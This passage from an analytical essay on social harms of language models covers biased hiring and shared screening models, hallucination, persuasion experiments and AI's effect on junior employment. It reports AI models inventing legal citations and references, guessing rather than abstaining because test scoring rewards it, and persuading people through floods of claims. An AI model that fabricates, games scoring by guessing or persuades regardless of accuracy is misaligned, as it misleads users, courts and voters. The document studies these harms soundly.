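The argument for counting it is based on the effect on the group. If the hundreds of summaries the recruiter reads are regularly less flattering to AAE speakers, he may come to expect less of them. Weidinger and colleagues point out that some stereotypes are detectable only over many samples. One story about a female nurse is unobjectionable, but a model that makes every nurse a woman gives readers a false picture of nurses. They also describe a "psychological tax" on people who have to live with norms that exclude them, which can affect people who haven't lost a job.

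This argument holds only if someone reads the text or acts on it. Hofmann and colleagues call the associations they found representational harms, but they measured how likely a model was to produce certain words in an experiment, which is evidence of a hazard. The amount of harm depends on how often the stereotype reaches people and what it does to them.

If the insulting summary leads the recruiter to reject the applicant, the representational harm adds to the allocative harm only if the summary also did damage beyond the lost interview, such as lowering the recruiter's opinion of the next AAE speaker.

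### One model, many employers

Suppose a screening model wrongly rejects 2% of qualified applicants. If a qualified person applies to ten companies whose models make independent errors, there is practically no chance that all ten will wrongly reject her. If the ten companies share one model that always gives the same answer, all ten will wrongly reject the same 2% of qualified applicants. The average is 0.2 wrong rejections per qualified applicant either way, but with a shared model those rejections all fall on the same people.

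Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalised algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) adds the hypothesis that systems will tend to reject the same people even if they share only some components, such as training data. Language models from different developers learn from much of the same web text, so an employer who avoids the market leader may still get similar assessments of job applicants.

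Bone and colleagues counted how often at least nine of their ten models rejected a given candidate in favour of the same rival. This would happen about 1% of the time if each model independently rejected half the candidates. It happened in 5.6% of cases before post-training and 17.3% afterwards (20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones). Most of the overall increase came from agreement about qualifications, which is what employers want. The 17.3% is not an estimate of how many job seekers would be shut out, because each candidate faced the same rival in front of all ten models, while real applicants meet different rivals at different companies.

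The pymetrics records show a milder version of the problem among real applicants. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. The average position rejected 41.8% of applications, so the figure would be roughly 3% if the four decisions were independent. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation. But when Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, at least 52 models recommended each applicant, though some applicants would have had to apply very widely to get a recommendation.

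In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply that a shared model doesn't exclude more people from work. If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people will be unemployed whether or not the employers share a model, because a company whose first choice has gone elsewhere hires the next person on the list. They also argue that a good model would respond to new qualifications and recent work, so the same people wouldn't necessarily stay at the bottom. A single model may also make discrimination easier to find and fix.

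This is a good reply to the claim that monoculture raises unemployment, but it does little for the qualified applicant in the 2%, whose job has gone to someone else and who can't show recent work if nobody hires her. According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman consider this kind of exclusion unfair even when the system is accurate overall. Hedden and Raghavan themselves accept that if every available model were extremely biased against some group or other, having all employers use the same model would guarantee that a whole group went without jobs, while a mixture of models might not. A mixture helps less if the models all have the same bias, as the ten models did with age.

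Employers could lose too. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that companies sharing an algorithm can end up with weaker hires, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the methods they would otherwise use. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) uses a different market model, in which companies do worse but applicants do better on average.

The case also shows a gap in the definition of allocative harm, which concerns unfairness between groups. The definition applies if the shared model rejects older people, but not if it rejects people for using two-column CVs, since they may have nothing else in common. These people lose just as much, so a list of harms that includes discrimination needs a separate entry for arbitrary exclusion.

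### Measuring the size of the harm

The size of an allocative harm depends on how many people lost an opportunity, how much each of them lost and for how long. Bommasani and colleagues come closest to counting the people affected. They estimate that 11,513 more applications from Black applicants and 29,320 more from Asian applicants would have received a recommendation if, in the positions that failed the four-fifths test, each group had been recommended at the same rate as the most successful group. These figures count applications rather than people, and are probably underestimates because 62% of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four racial groups in the analysis.

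The loss per person is harder to establish, because a recommendation only puts an application in front of a recruiter. If, for illustration, one in twenty of the 11,513 would have led to a job, 576 people missed out on one. The total loss would be 144 years of employment if each person found similar work after three months, or 576 years if it took them a year. The pymetrics data include recommendations but not hires or wages, so they don't show which figure is more accurate.

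How long someone is unemployed also affects how bad each month is. Long unemployment can use up savings, damage health and discourage people from applying at all, so a year without work for one person may be worse than a month for each of twelve people. Pymetrics kept applicants' game results and reused them for up to 330 days, so one bad session could hurt someone's applications for most of a year.

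Even a good estimate of these losses would overstate the net loss to all workers, because other people presumably got most of the jobs. Much of the harm lies in who was left out and why, which a total of years worked would not measure.

To measure representational harm, an analyst would need to know how many people read the stereotyped text, how it changed their treatment of the group and how long the change lasted. The experiments on dialect measure none of these. A study could start by giving recruiters biased and unbiased summaries of the same applicants, then checking months later how they judged new applicants.

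## False information

Language models can give people false beliefs about medicines, the law or elections. Writers on AI worry about consequences ranging from a single overdose to the failure of democratic institutions, and they often treat four different problems as one.

Suppose a country is about to hold a referendum on building nuclear power stations. If a voter asks a chatbot what the last station cost and it gives a tenth of the true figure, that is misinformation, because nobody intended to mislead her. If a campaigner uses a model to write hundreds of posts by invented residents about a radiation leak that he knows never happened, that is disinformation. Another campaign might run a chatbot that wins voters over with accurate figures on emissions. This is persuasion, which can use true or false content. Voters may also stop agreeing on what would settle a question, for example on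 whether the safety regulator's inspection reports count as evidence. This is a loss of shared standards for what is true, which Weidinger and colleagues call "shared epistemology".

A remedy for one problem may do nothing for another. A more accurate model would help the voter who asked about costs, but a better model might also help the campaigner write more convincing false posts. Shared standards can break down even without false statements, because people can also distrust true ones.

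### Why models state falsehoods

A model learns which text is likely, and likely text can be false. Weidinger and colleagues add that some sentences, such as "Obama is US president", are true only at certain times, and the training text often doesn't include the date.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a mathematical account of these errors. "Hallucination" is the field's word for a plausible falsehood that a model produces. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. They consider an easier task, in which the model only has to label statements as valid or erroneous, and half of the statements are errors. A statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. They then prove that:

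error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × labelling error rate − V/E − δ

V/E is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible errors, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. Both are small in the cases of most interest. For example, each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones. If a model would mislabel 10% of statements about birthdays, roughly 20% or more of the birthdays it generates will be wrong. Intuitively, probabilities must add up to one, so any probability the model doesn't assign to true statements goes to something else, which is usually false.

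This holds even if every sentence in the training text is true. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one that it hasn't memorised. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Their theorem doesn't make false answers inevitable, because a model can answer "I don't know" instead. Post-training could teach it to do so, but most of the tests that developers compete on give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A model with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining. If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, guessing would score 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, and abstaining would be better. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how the main tests are scored, not just add more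 tests for hallucination. To illustrate the problem, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that post-training makes models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. However, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human raters often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one, so training on their ratings can reward fabrication. Further improvement seems possible, since *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. It also cites a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs, but the proof does not establish how often errors occur, which matters more to someone who wants advice about a medicine.

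Many chatbots now search the web or a database and base their answers on the documents they find, a method called retrieval. This helps with recent and obscure facts, but the search may find an outdated page, or the model may misread a good one. In law, a citation can be real and still not support the claim. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that evaluators should check whether the cited authority supports the claim in the relevant jurisdiction on the relevant date.

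### How often answers are wrong

*Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, reports one of the largest tests of AI answers about news. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. These problems include missing sources and opinions presented as fact, so the 45% is not the share of answers that were false. Major accuracy problems appeared in 20% of answers, and serious sourcing problems in 31%. The results call for some caution because the assessors worked for organisations that compete with chatbots for audiences. The products were also improving. According to ASIS International, the share of answers about BBC news with significant problems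 fell from 51% to 37% between two studies in 2025.

A newer test, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), produced more favourable results. NPR, an American broadcaster, and NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, wrote 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots corrected the false story about three-quarters of the time and left it unchallenged less often than search engines did. This comparison favoured search engines, because NPR counted a search as a failure only if all the relevant links on the first page gave false information. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the ordinary links. All the questions were in English and designed to mislead, and Google objected that people rarely ask such questions.

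For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same ordinary questions every day for ten weeks. On the 22 questions it analysed, many answers were accurate and none repeated the core misinformation on the sensitive civic topics. But some presented outdated figures as current, or described a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere.

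Medical studies tend to be small and limited to one condition. *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* rated 53 of 61 answers fully accurate in 2024 and 57 of 61 in 2026, a difference that could be due to chance. *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery* found that 17.3% of experts' answers about weight-loss surgery were incorrect, compared with 5.4% of answers from chatbots that are now old. This result covers only one surgical topic, so it doesn't show that chatbots are generally more accurate than doctors, but it does show why an error rate needs a human baseline.

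Legal answers seem to be worse. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a test in which commercial legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, and another in which general-purpose models did so on at least 58%. Because the studies were separate, the gap is only a rough guide to how much retrieval helps. The 58% figure is also old. It was GPT-4's rate in a 2024 study of questions about federal court cases, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026). Newer models haven't always been better, though. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a comparison in which GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

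Some of these fabrications reach judges. One public tracker lists 2,203 court cases involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. Automated checking is still weak. For *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) inserted errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. A GPT-5 agent that could look things up found 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that were correct, was only 55.0%. This implies that more than half of its warnings were false alarms.

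Scientific papers offer the best measurement of false information outside a laboratory, because a cited paper either exists or doesn't. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Even before ChatGPT, some references matched no publication because of typing errors and gaps in databases, so they counted only the rise above that earlier rate. Assuming that trends up to August continued, they estimate that the four collections they studied gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. In August, the excess was between 0.2% and 0.4% of references in three collections and 1.9% in the fourth, which covers social science, law and the humanities. Most affected papers contained a few invented references among many real ones, so a handful of careless authors can't explain the rise.

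These error rates measure a hazard, not the harm to readers. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) cites OpenAI's report that more than 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice. If, for illustration, 1% of them got a dangerous answer in a given week and one in a thousand of those acted on it, 2,300 people would be in danger. Better tests could measure how often the answers are dangerous, but not how often people act on them.

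### Persuasion

People can also use models to change minds on purpose. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. Several of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group talked with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

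Members of the public moved opinion by 4.7 points more than the control conversation. The human experts were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than they did. Coaching the debaters with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

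The AI systems' advantage over the debaters seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups in the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims for 75%. Participants could barely tell when a partner's claims were inaccurate. A persuader with no regard for the truth may therefore lose little persuasiveness, at least within a single conversation.

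In another experiment, professional fundraisers and an AI system asked participants to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence. This shows that AI can affect behaviour as well as survey answers, though the sums were tiny.

Most of these effects had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, and they detected no effect on a new donation. The participants were also paid volunteers who typically spent 14 minutes talking with a stranger, which is more attention than most campaigns get.

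Evidence from a real election points to smaller effects. Hackenburg and colleagues cite 59 randomised experiments in which Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested political adverts on 34,000 people during the 2016 American presidential campaign. The adverts had small but detectable effects on voting preferences, whatever the message, sender or audience. These experiments predate modern chatbots and tested adverts rather than conversations, but they are a reason not to assume that a 13-point shift in a paid experiment would mean an equal swing in an election.

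### From false beliefs to damaged institutions

Some catastrophic-risk lists include AI propaganda because they assume that enough false beliefs can damage a democracy. That argument has five premises:

1. Models produce more false or persuasive content.
2. People see it.
3. It changes what they believe.
4. The changes do not cancel out.
5. Institutions fail as a result.

The court filings and invented references are good evidence that models produce a lot of false content. NPR also reports that propagandists have used AI to increase the output of at least one pro-Kremlin site. But the first premise holds only if people encounter more falsehood than they otherwise would, and a chatbot often replaces a search engine, a newspaper or a misinformed friend. In NPR's test, the chatbots did better than search. A study by Lennart Luettgau and colleagues, which Hackenburg and colleagues cite, found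 that conversations with AI increased political knowledge as much as searching the internet did.

Accurate chatbots could still have bad side effects. *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization* (2026) presents an economic model in which consumers choose between AI answers and content from producers with their own agendas. In the model, balanced AI answers can lead the remaining producers to make their content more polarised. The result is theoretical, and nobody has yet established how large the effect is in practice.

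On the second premise, the audience for chatbots is clearly large. The EBU cites a survey in which 7% of people who read news online, and 15% of those under 25, got news from AI assistants. Much less is known about how many people see AI-written propaganda on websites and social media. The campaigner who invented a radiation leak, for example, may write a thousand excellent posts that only twelve people read. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that researchers have concentrated on how convincing a message is and neglected how many people it reaches.

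The third premise has the best evidence, but most of it covers the short term. Repeated exposure could make up for the decay that Hackenburg and colleagues found. *The Paradox of Small Effects* (2023) points out that a single advert is a tiny part of a lifetime's exposure to political messages, so a small effect per advert is compatible with a large total effect. The total could also be small. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) notes that academics have generally accepted that the effects of partisan media accumulate over multiple exposures, but describes this as an assumption that needs investigation.

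There is much less evidence on the fourth premise. Suppose a campaign's chatbot reaches 100,000 referendum voters and 2% of them switch from no to yes. The yes side gains 2,000 votes and the no side loses 2,000, so the margin moves by 4,000. If the other campaign has an equally good chatbot and the same reach, the margin may return to where it started. It will not return if only one side can afford the best model, or if the developer decides which positions the model will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues raised both possibilities but did not test them.

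Governments may already have some one-sided influence on models' answers. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders when researchers asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers attributed this to the state's control of the media and found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom.

Even if two opposing campaigns cancelled each other out perfectly in a vote, they could still leave people misinformed. If one convinces 2,000 people that reactors explode like bombs and the other convinces another 2,000 that nuclear waste is harmless, the result of the vote may be unchanged, but 4,000 people now hold a false belief about nuclear power.

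The fifth premise has the weakest support. Jean Philip De Tender, the EBU's deputy director general, said that people who don't know what to trust "end up trusting nothing at all", which can deter them from taking part in democracy. The worry is reasonable, but the EBU's assessors rated answers and did not measure trust or turnout. Heise's *European Broadcasting Union* offers slightly more direct evidence from a survey in which 42% of adults said they trust the original news outlet less if an AI answer contains errors. But people may not act as their survey answers suggest, and losing trust in an outlet is much less serious than the failure of an institution.

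*AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) describes a possible future in which many groups use persuasion tools, society splits into isolated communities that share little information, and people lose trust in all sources. *Expert Assessment* (2025) likewise links AI disinformation to the loss of the shared understanding of reality needed for collective action on the environment. To test these accounts, researchers would need to follow trust and political behaviour for years and separate AI's effects from those of social media, economic trouble and politicians who lie.

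There is some direct evidence that false content strains courts and scientific publishing. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints with suspect references through to publication and found that 85.3% of the invented references survived editing and peer review. Courts spend time checking citations and holding hearings on sanctions. Both institutions still function, and courts have responded with fines and new rules. There is much less evidence that false content makes an institution fail than that it makes its work slower and less reliable. Whether eroded trust could contribute to a wider collapse depends on what else goes wrong at the same time.

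### A correct but one-sided answer

Suppose five million people ask the same chatbot whether to vote for new nuclear power stations. It gives each of them ten true statements about low emissions and good safety records but leaves out the cost of construction and the problem of storing waste. If the omission changes 1% of their votes, 50,000 people switch to voting for the power stations.

This answer leaves out the costs but contains no false statements, so it is not misinformation in the narrow sense and would pass a test that checked each statement. Weidinger and colleagues use a wider definition that includes misleading information. Wider tests could also catch the omission, since the EBU's assessors looked at context and Full Fact scores balance on civic questions. If the developer left out the costs in order to win the referendum, the answer would share the intent of disinformation despite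 containing nothing false. It would not necessarily damage shared standards, and might lead more voters to agree.

The voters are harmed because they decide without facts they would have wanted. The referendum is also harmed because a single chatbot repeats the same omission five million times, whereas the different biases of ten newspapers may roughly balance each other. Scale causes harm in a similar way when many employers share one hiring model.

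Every answer leaves something out, and adding more sides doesn't always improve it. A chatbot that gave equal space to the claim that vaccines cause autism would mislead people more than one that left the claim out. A better test of whether an omission is misleading is whether many users would change their decision if they learned what was missing. A developer could test this by showing some users the missing facts, but someone would still have to choose which facts to show, and opposing campaigns in a referendum would want different ones.

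## Job loss and unequal gains

Automation can change how many jobs there are, what they pay and who keeps the money an employer saves. In 2022, Weidinger and colleagues labelled greater inequality and worse jobs as "anticipated". By late 2026, economists had several years of payroll records, job adverts and surveys, but they still disagreed about how much of the change was due to AI.

### One automated task, several outcomes

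A firm can automate part of a job without anyone losing work. Suppose an insurance company employs 100 claims clerks at $40,000 each, and they spend 30% of their time writing case notes. The company takes in $6 million a year and pays the clerks $4 million, and its owners get the other $2 million. It then starts using a language model that writes all the notes at negligible cost, so 70 clerks could now handle the same number of claims. The company has several options:

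| What the company does | Clerks | Pay per clerk | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (before automation) | 100 | $40,000 | $2.0m |
| Shortens the working week by 30% on full pay | 100 | $40,000 | $2.0m |
| Cuts 30 jobs and shares the saved wages among the other clerks | 70 | $57,100 | $2.0m |
| Cuts everyone's hours and pay by 30% and passes the saving to customers | 100 | $28,000 | $2.0m |
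| Keeps everyone and takes on 43% more claims | 100 | $40,000 | $4.6m |
| Cuts 30 jobs and keeps the saving | 70 | $40,000 | $3.2m |

If the company automates a task and gives its clerks a shorter week on full pay, nobody is poorer. If it shares the saved wages, some clerks lose their jobs, but pay doesn't fall and profits don't rise. Cutting hours lowers pay without job losses or higher profits. If the company takes on more claims, no clerk loses a job or any pay, but the clerks' share of its income falls from 67% to 47%. People usually fear the outcome in the last row, where clerks lose jobs and the owners gain. Work can also get worse without changing any of these numbers, for instance if the company uses software to track each clerk's hourly output.

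The company can get down to 70 clerks without dismissing anyone. If ten leave each year, it can get there in three years by not replacing them. The 30 people it would otherwise have hired won't know that they missed out on a job.

### The gap among young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports this kind of missing hire as its main finding. It uses records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month between January 2021 and June 2026. It ranks occupations in five groups by "exposure", an estimate of how many of their tasks a language model could take over or speed up. Exposure is measured for the occupation, so it doesn't show whether a particular employer uses AI.

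Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. This gap was 15% in data up to July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group still grew by about 4%. Young workers in exposed jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before, so the gap comes from reduced hiring.

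Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their figures are descriptive and do not estimate the effect of AI, though some of their results point to AI. The decline is steepest in occupations where people mostly have Claude do a task for them, and the researchers found no similar decline where people mostly use it as an aid. Differences in how sensitive occupations are to interest rates, which rose in 2022, explain almost none of the decline.

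Other results are less clear. The gap for young workers between the most and least exposed groups is 18 percentage points, but it halves to 9 when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation. Something else may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted education during the pandemic. Or AI may be best at what people learn in formal education, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The ADP sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the ADP data but 2.2 points in a large government survey, too small to distinguish from zero.

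Evidence from other countries is mixed. In Germany, the number of full-time workers aged 20 to 24 in highly exposed occupations fell from about 279,000 to 239,000 after the third quarter of 2022, while total employment in those occupations grew by 1.8%, according to Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026). Bertheau's *Après ChatGPT, moins d'embauches pour les juniors, quels risques pour l'avenir ?* (2026) reports that in France, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed. But IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) describes another French study in which vacancies in exposed occupations fell about as much for people with more than four years' experience as for beginners.

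Of the evidence that AI is reducing youth hiring, the Canadian figures fit worst. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that the hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure to AI, and from 3.2% to 3% in jobs that AI could more easily replace. If AI were the main cause, one would expect a larger fall in the jobs it could more easily replace.

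### AI or remote work?

Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that studies based on occupations' exposure to AI blame AI for an effect of remote work on junior hiring. The two causes are hard to separate because they affect much the same occupations. Software developers rank near the top for both AI exposure and remote work, electricians rank near the bottom for both, and the correlation between the two rankings is 0.77. Remote work could plausibly reduce junior hiring because beginners need supervision and learn from the people around them, which is harder when everyone is at home.

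Lambert and Schindler analysed 243 million new hires, taken from CVs, and 407 million online job adverts from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they tested AI exposure alone, the junior share of new hires fell by about 5 percentage points more by 2025 in occupations that were two standard deviations more exposed. Testing remote work alone gave a similar result. When they tested both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. They also found that firms and regions that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors.

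The timing seems to support them. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT's release.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that accounting for remote work narrows their gap only from 18 points to 15. They also find a gap among jobs that people cannot do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. They agree that exposed occupations were already losing ground before ChatGPT, but attribute much of that to the end of a pandemic boom. By November 2022 these occupations had roughly returned to their pre-pandemic position relative to others, and young workers' employment in them then kept falling for more than three years. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's method to the ADP records, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share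 of hires. They conclude that the disagreement probably comes from the data.

Neither study can settle the question, because neither has data on which employers use AI. Lambert and Schindler also limit their claim to the relative hiring of junior and senior workers up to 2025, and say that AI may still have strong effects on work. The two causes may be linked. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* argues that remote work split junior jobs into routine digital tasks that a machine could then do. If so, remote work and AI jointly caused some of the effect, and a calculation that holds remote work constant could understate the role of AI.

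Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at unemployment instead. They used a monthly American household survey to follow graduates aged 22 to 25 from June to August 2026, when many were looking for a first job. Unemployment did not spike compared with the previous four summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively searching added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase. They also found some evidence of a link with remote work.

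This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in graduate employment in 2026, but it is compatible with the payroll results. A graduate who wanted to be a research analyst but works in a café still counts as employed. If AI had already reduced hiring in 2024 and 2025, comparing 2026 with those summers would also understate its effect.

### Employers that use AI

A better test is to follow firms that are known to have adopted AI. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) did this for Denmark's central bank in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, combining an official survey of technology use with monthly wage records. They compared employment at firms that first used AI in 2023 with each firm's earlier trend. By late 2025, employment had fallen behind trend by 11% more at adopters than at non-adopters. This gap came entirely from firms with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff, and was larger in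 exposed occupations (25%) than in others (7%). Again, the cause was reduced hiring, not layoffs.

This comes closer to measuring AI's effect than the exposure studies, but firms choose whether to adopt AI. A manager who already plans to freeze hiring may buy it to cope with fewer staff, in which case the freeze caused the adoption. The shrinking firms were also too small to affect national employment. Denmark's exposed industries did lose jobs, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of the decline to AI adoption.

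The OECD's *The employment impact of AI* draws on surveys of employers in 14 countries and finds no widespread displacement. According to Kurir's *Mladi bez iskustva prvi na udaru*, a Serbian account of the results, 11% of employers that use AI had cut staff in the previous year. Of those, 9% said AI was the main reason, which is about 1% of all employers using AI. Sostav's *ИИ пока не приводит к массовым увольнениям*, a Russian account, adds that 12% of employers that do not use AI had also cut staff. These answers depend on managers knowing, and admitting, why they cut jobs. Questions about cuts also miss reduced hiring, such as when a growing firm hires five people instead of ten.

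Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026) describes interviews by Anthropic's economists with people at 58 American companies. Only two companies had eliminated a whole role and dismissed someone because of automation, but two thirds said they were hiring fewer people than they would without AI. All 58 were Anthropic customers and the sample was not random, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere. Nine companies had cut contractors, many of them abroad, and one financial firm had dropped well over a hundred. American payroll data would not include the foreign contractors.

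The largest estimates of missing jobs are the hardest to attribute to language models. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. The researchers who produced that figure warn that higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom may explain part of it. Some lists of catastrophic risks include mass unemployment, but the evidence from 2026 shows nothing close to that.

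### Pay, working conditions and profits

Automation can raise or lower pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite work by David Autor and Neil Thompson, who argue that the effect depends on whether the automated tasks need expertise. If a model writes the clerks' routine notes, the remaining work needs more skill, so there may be fewer clerks but they may earn more. If the model judges doubtful claims, the company can hire less skilled people and pay them less.

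Most of the studies so far find little change in pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found only small differences in base salaries between jobs more and less exposed to AI, though their data exclude bonuses and overtime. Bonin and colleagues found no effect on wages. But Lambert and Schindler cite a study by José Azar and colleagues that found starting pay for junior positions fell by 6.3% in exposed firms. *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (Temple University, 2026) reports that Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent negative effect of AI exposure.

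In the Anthropic interviews, some jobs got better and others got worse. One department head checks every morning how much each person worked per hour, which worries the staff. At other companies, software developers now also help design products and talk to customers. Some workers keep the time they save for themselves, which amounts to an unofficial shorter week on full pay. One manager complained that employees used the ten hours a week they saved to walk their dogs.

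The employment studies count jobs and wages, so they don't show how much of the gain goes to owners. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. If pay per worker and prices stayed the same, total wages would fall by about 1.5% relative to output, so a firm that spends 60% of its income on wages would then spend about 59%. This shift is small and rests on forecasts, and employees in the same study expected AI to increase employment.

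### In what sense job loss is a harm

Losing her job sets a clerk back, so it harms her even if the economy grows. Economists reply that the gains can outweigh such harms. If the insurance company dismisses 30 clerks and each takes six months to find a similar job, they lose $600,000 in total. The company saves $1.2 million every year, so it could repay the clerks in full and still be $600,000 better off after the first year.

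Past technologies also ended many jobs, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that people kept finding work and real wages rose. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), which uses American data from 1978 to 1998, argues that job losses appear before new jobs do. It also counts employment at new firms separately from employment at existing ones. A study that follows only established firms could therefore detect the losses and miss some of the gains.

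The fairness reply is that the clerks get nothing from the company's ability to repay them. Unless the company or the government actually does so, the owners gain while 30 other people bear the loss. A defender of the company might say that nobody is entitled to a job that is no longer needed, and that a clerk can just as easily lose her job to a better-run competitor. That is a good argument against treating every lost job as a wrong, but a weaker one against compensation, since a society can decide to help people who lose their jobs for either reason.

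Reduced hiring makes compensation harder. Severance pay goes to people who had a job, and a graduate who was never hired cannot prove that she would otherwise have been. She may also lose more than a few months' pay, because people learn much of their trade in their first jobs. Lambert and Schindler cite research showing lasting damage to groups of workers who enter a bad job market.

The economic argument is also weaker for beginners. A firm that trains a beginner loses some of the benefit if she leaves for another employer, so firms tend to hire fewer beginners than would be best for the economy. If every insurer now saves money by hiring fewer junior clerks and expects to recruit experienced ones later, there may be too few experienced clerks to hire. Cutting junior jobs could then be inefficient as well as unfair.

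Money may not replace everything that people lose with a job. Irwin and Brown quote Gene Sperling, a former adviser to three American presidents, who wants governments to prioritise full employment over cash payments. He would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services, partly because workers can demand better pay and conditions when employers compete for them. The right remedy also depends on why the jobs disappeared. If Lambert and Schindler are right, better management of remote staff could bring back many junior jobs, but it would do little to restore jobs lost to AI.

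### The people who label training data

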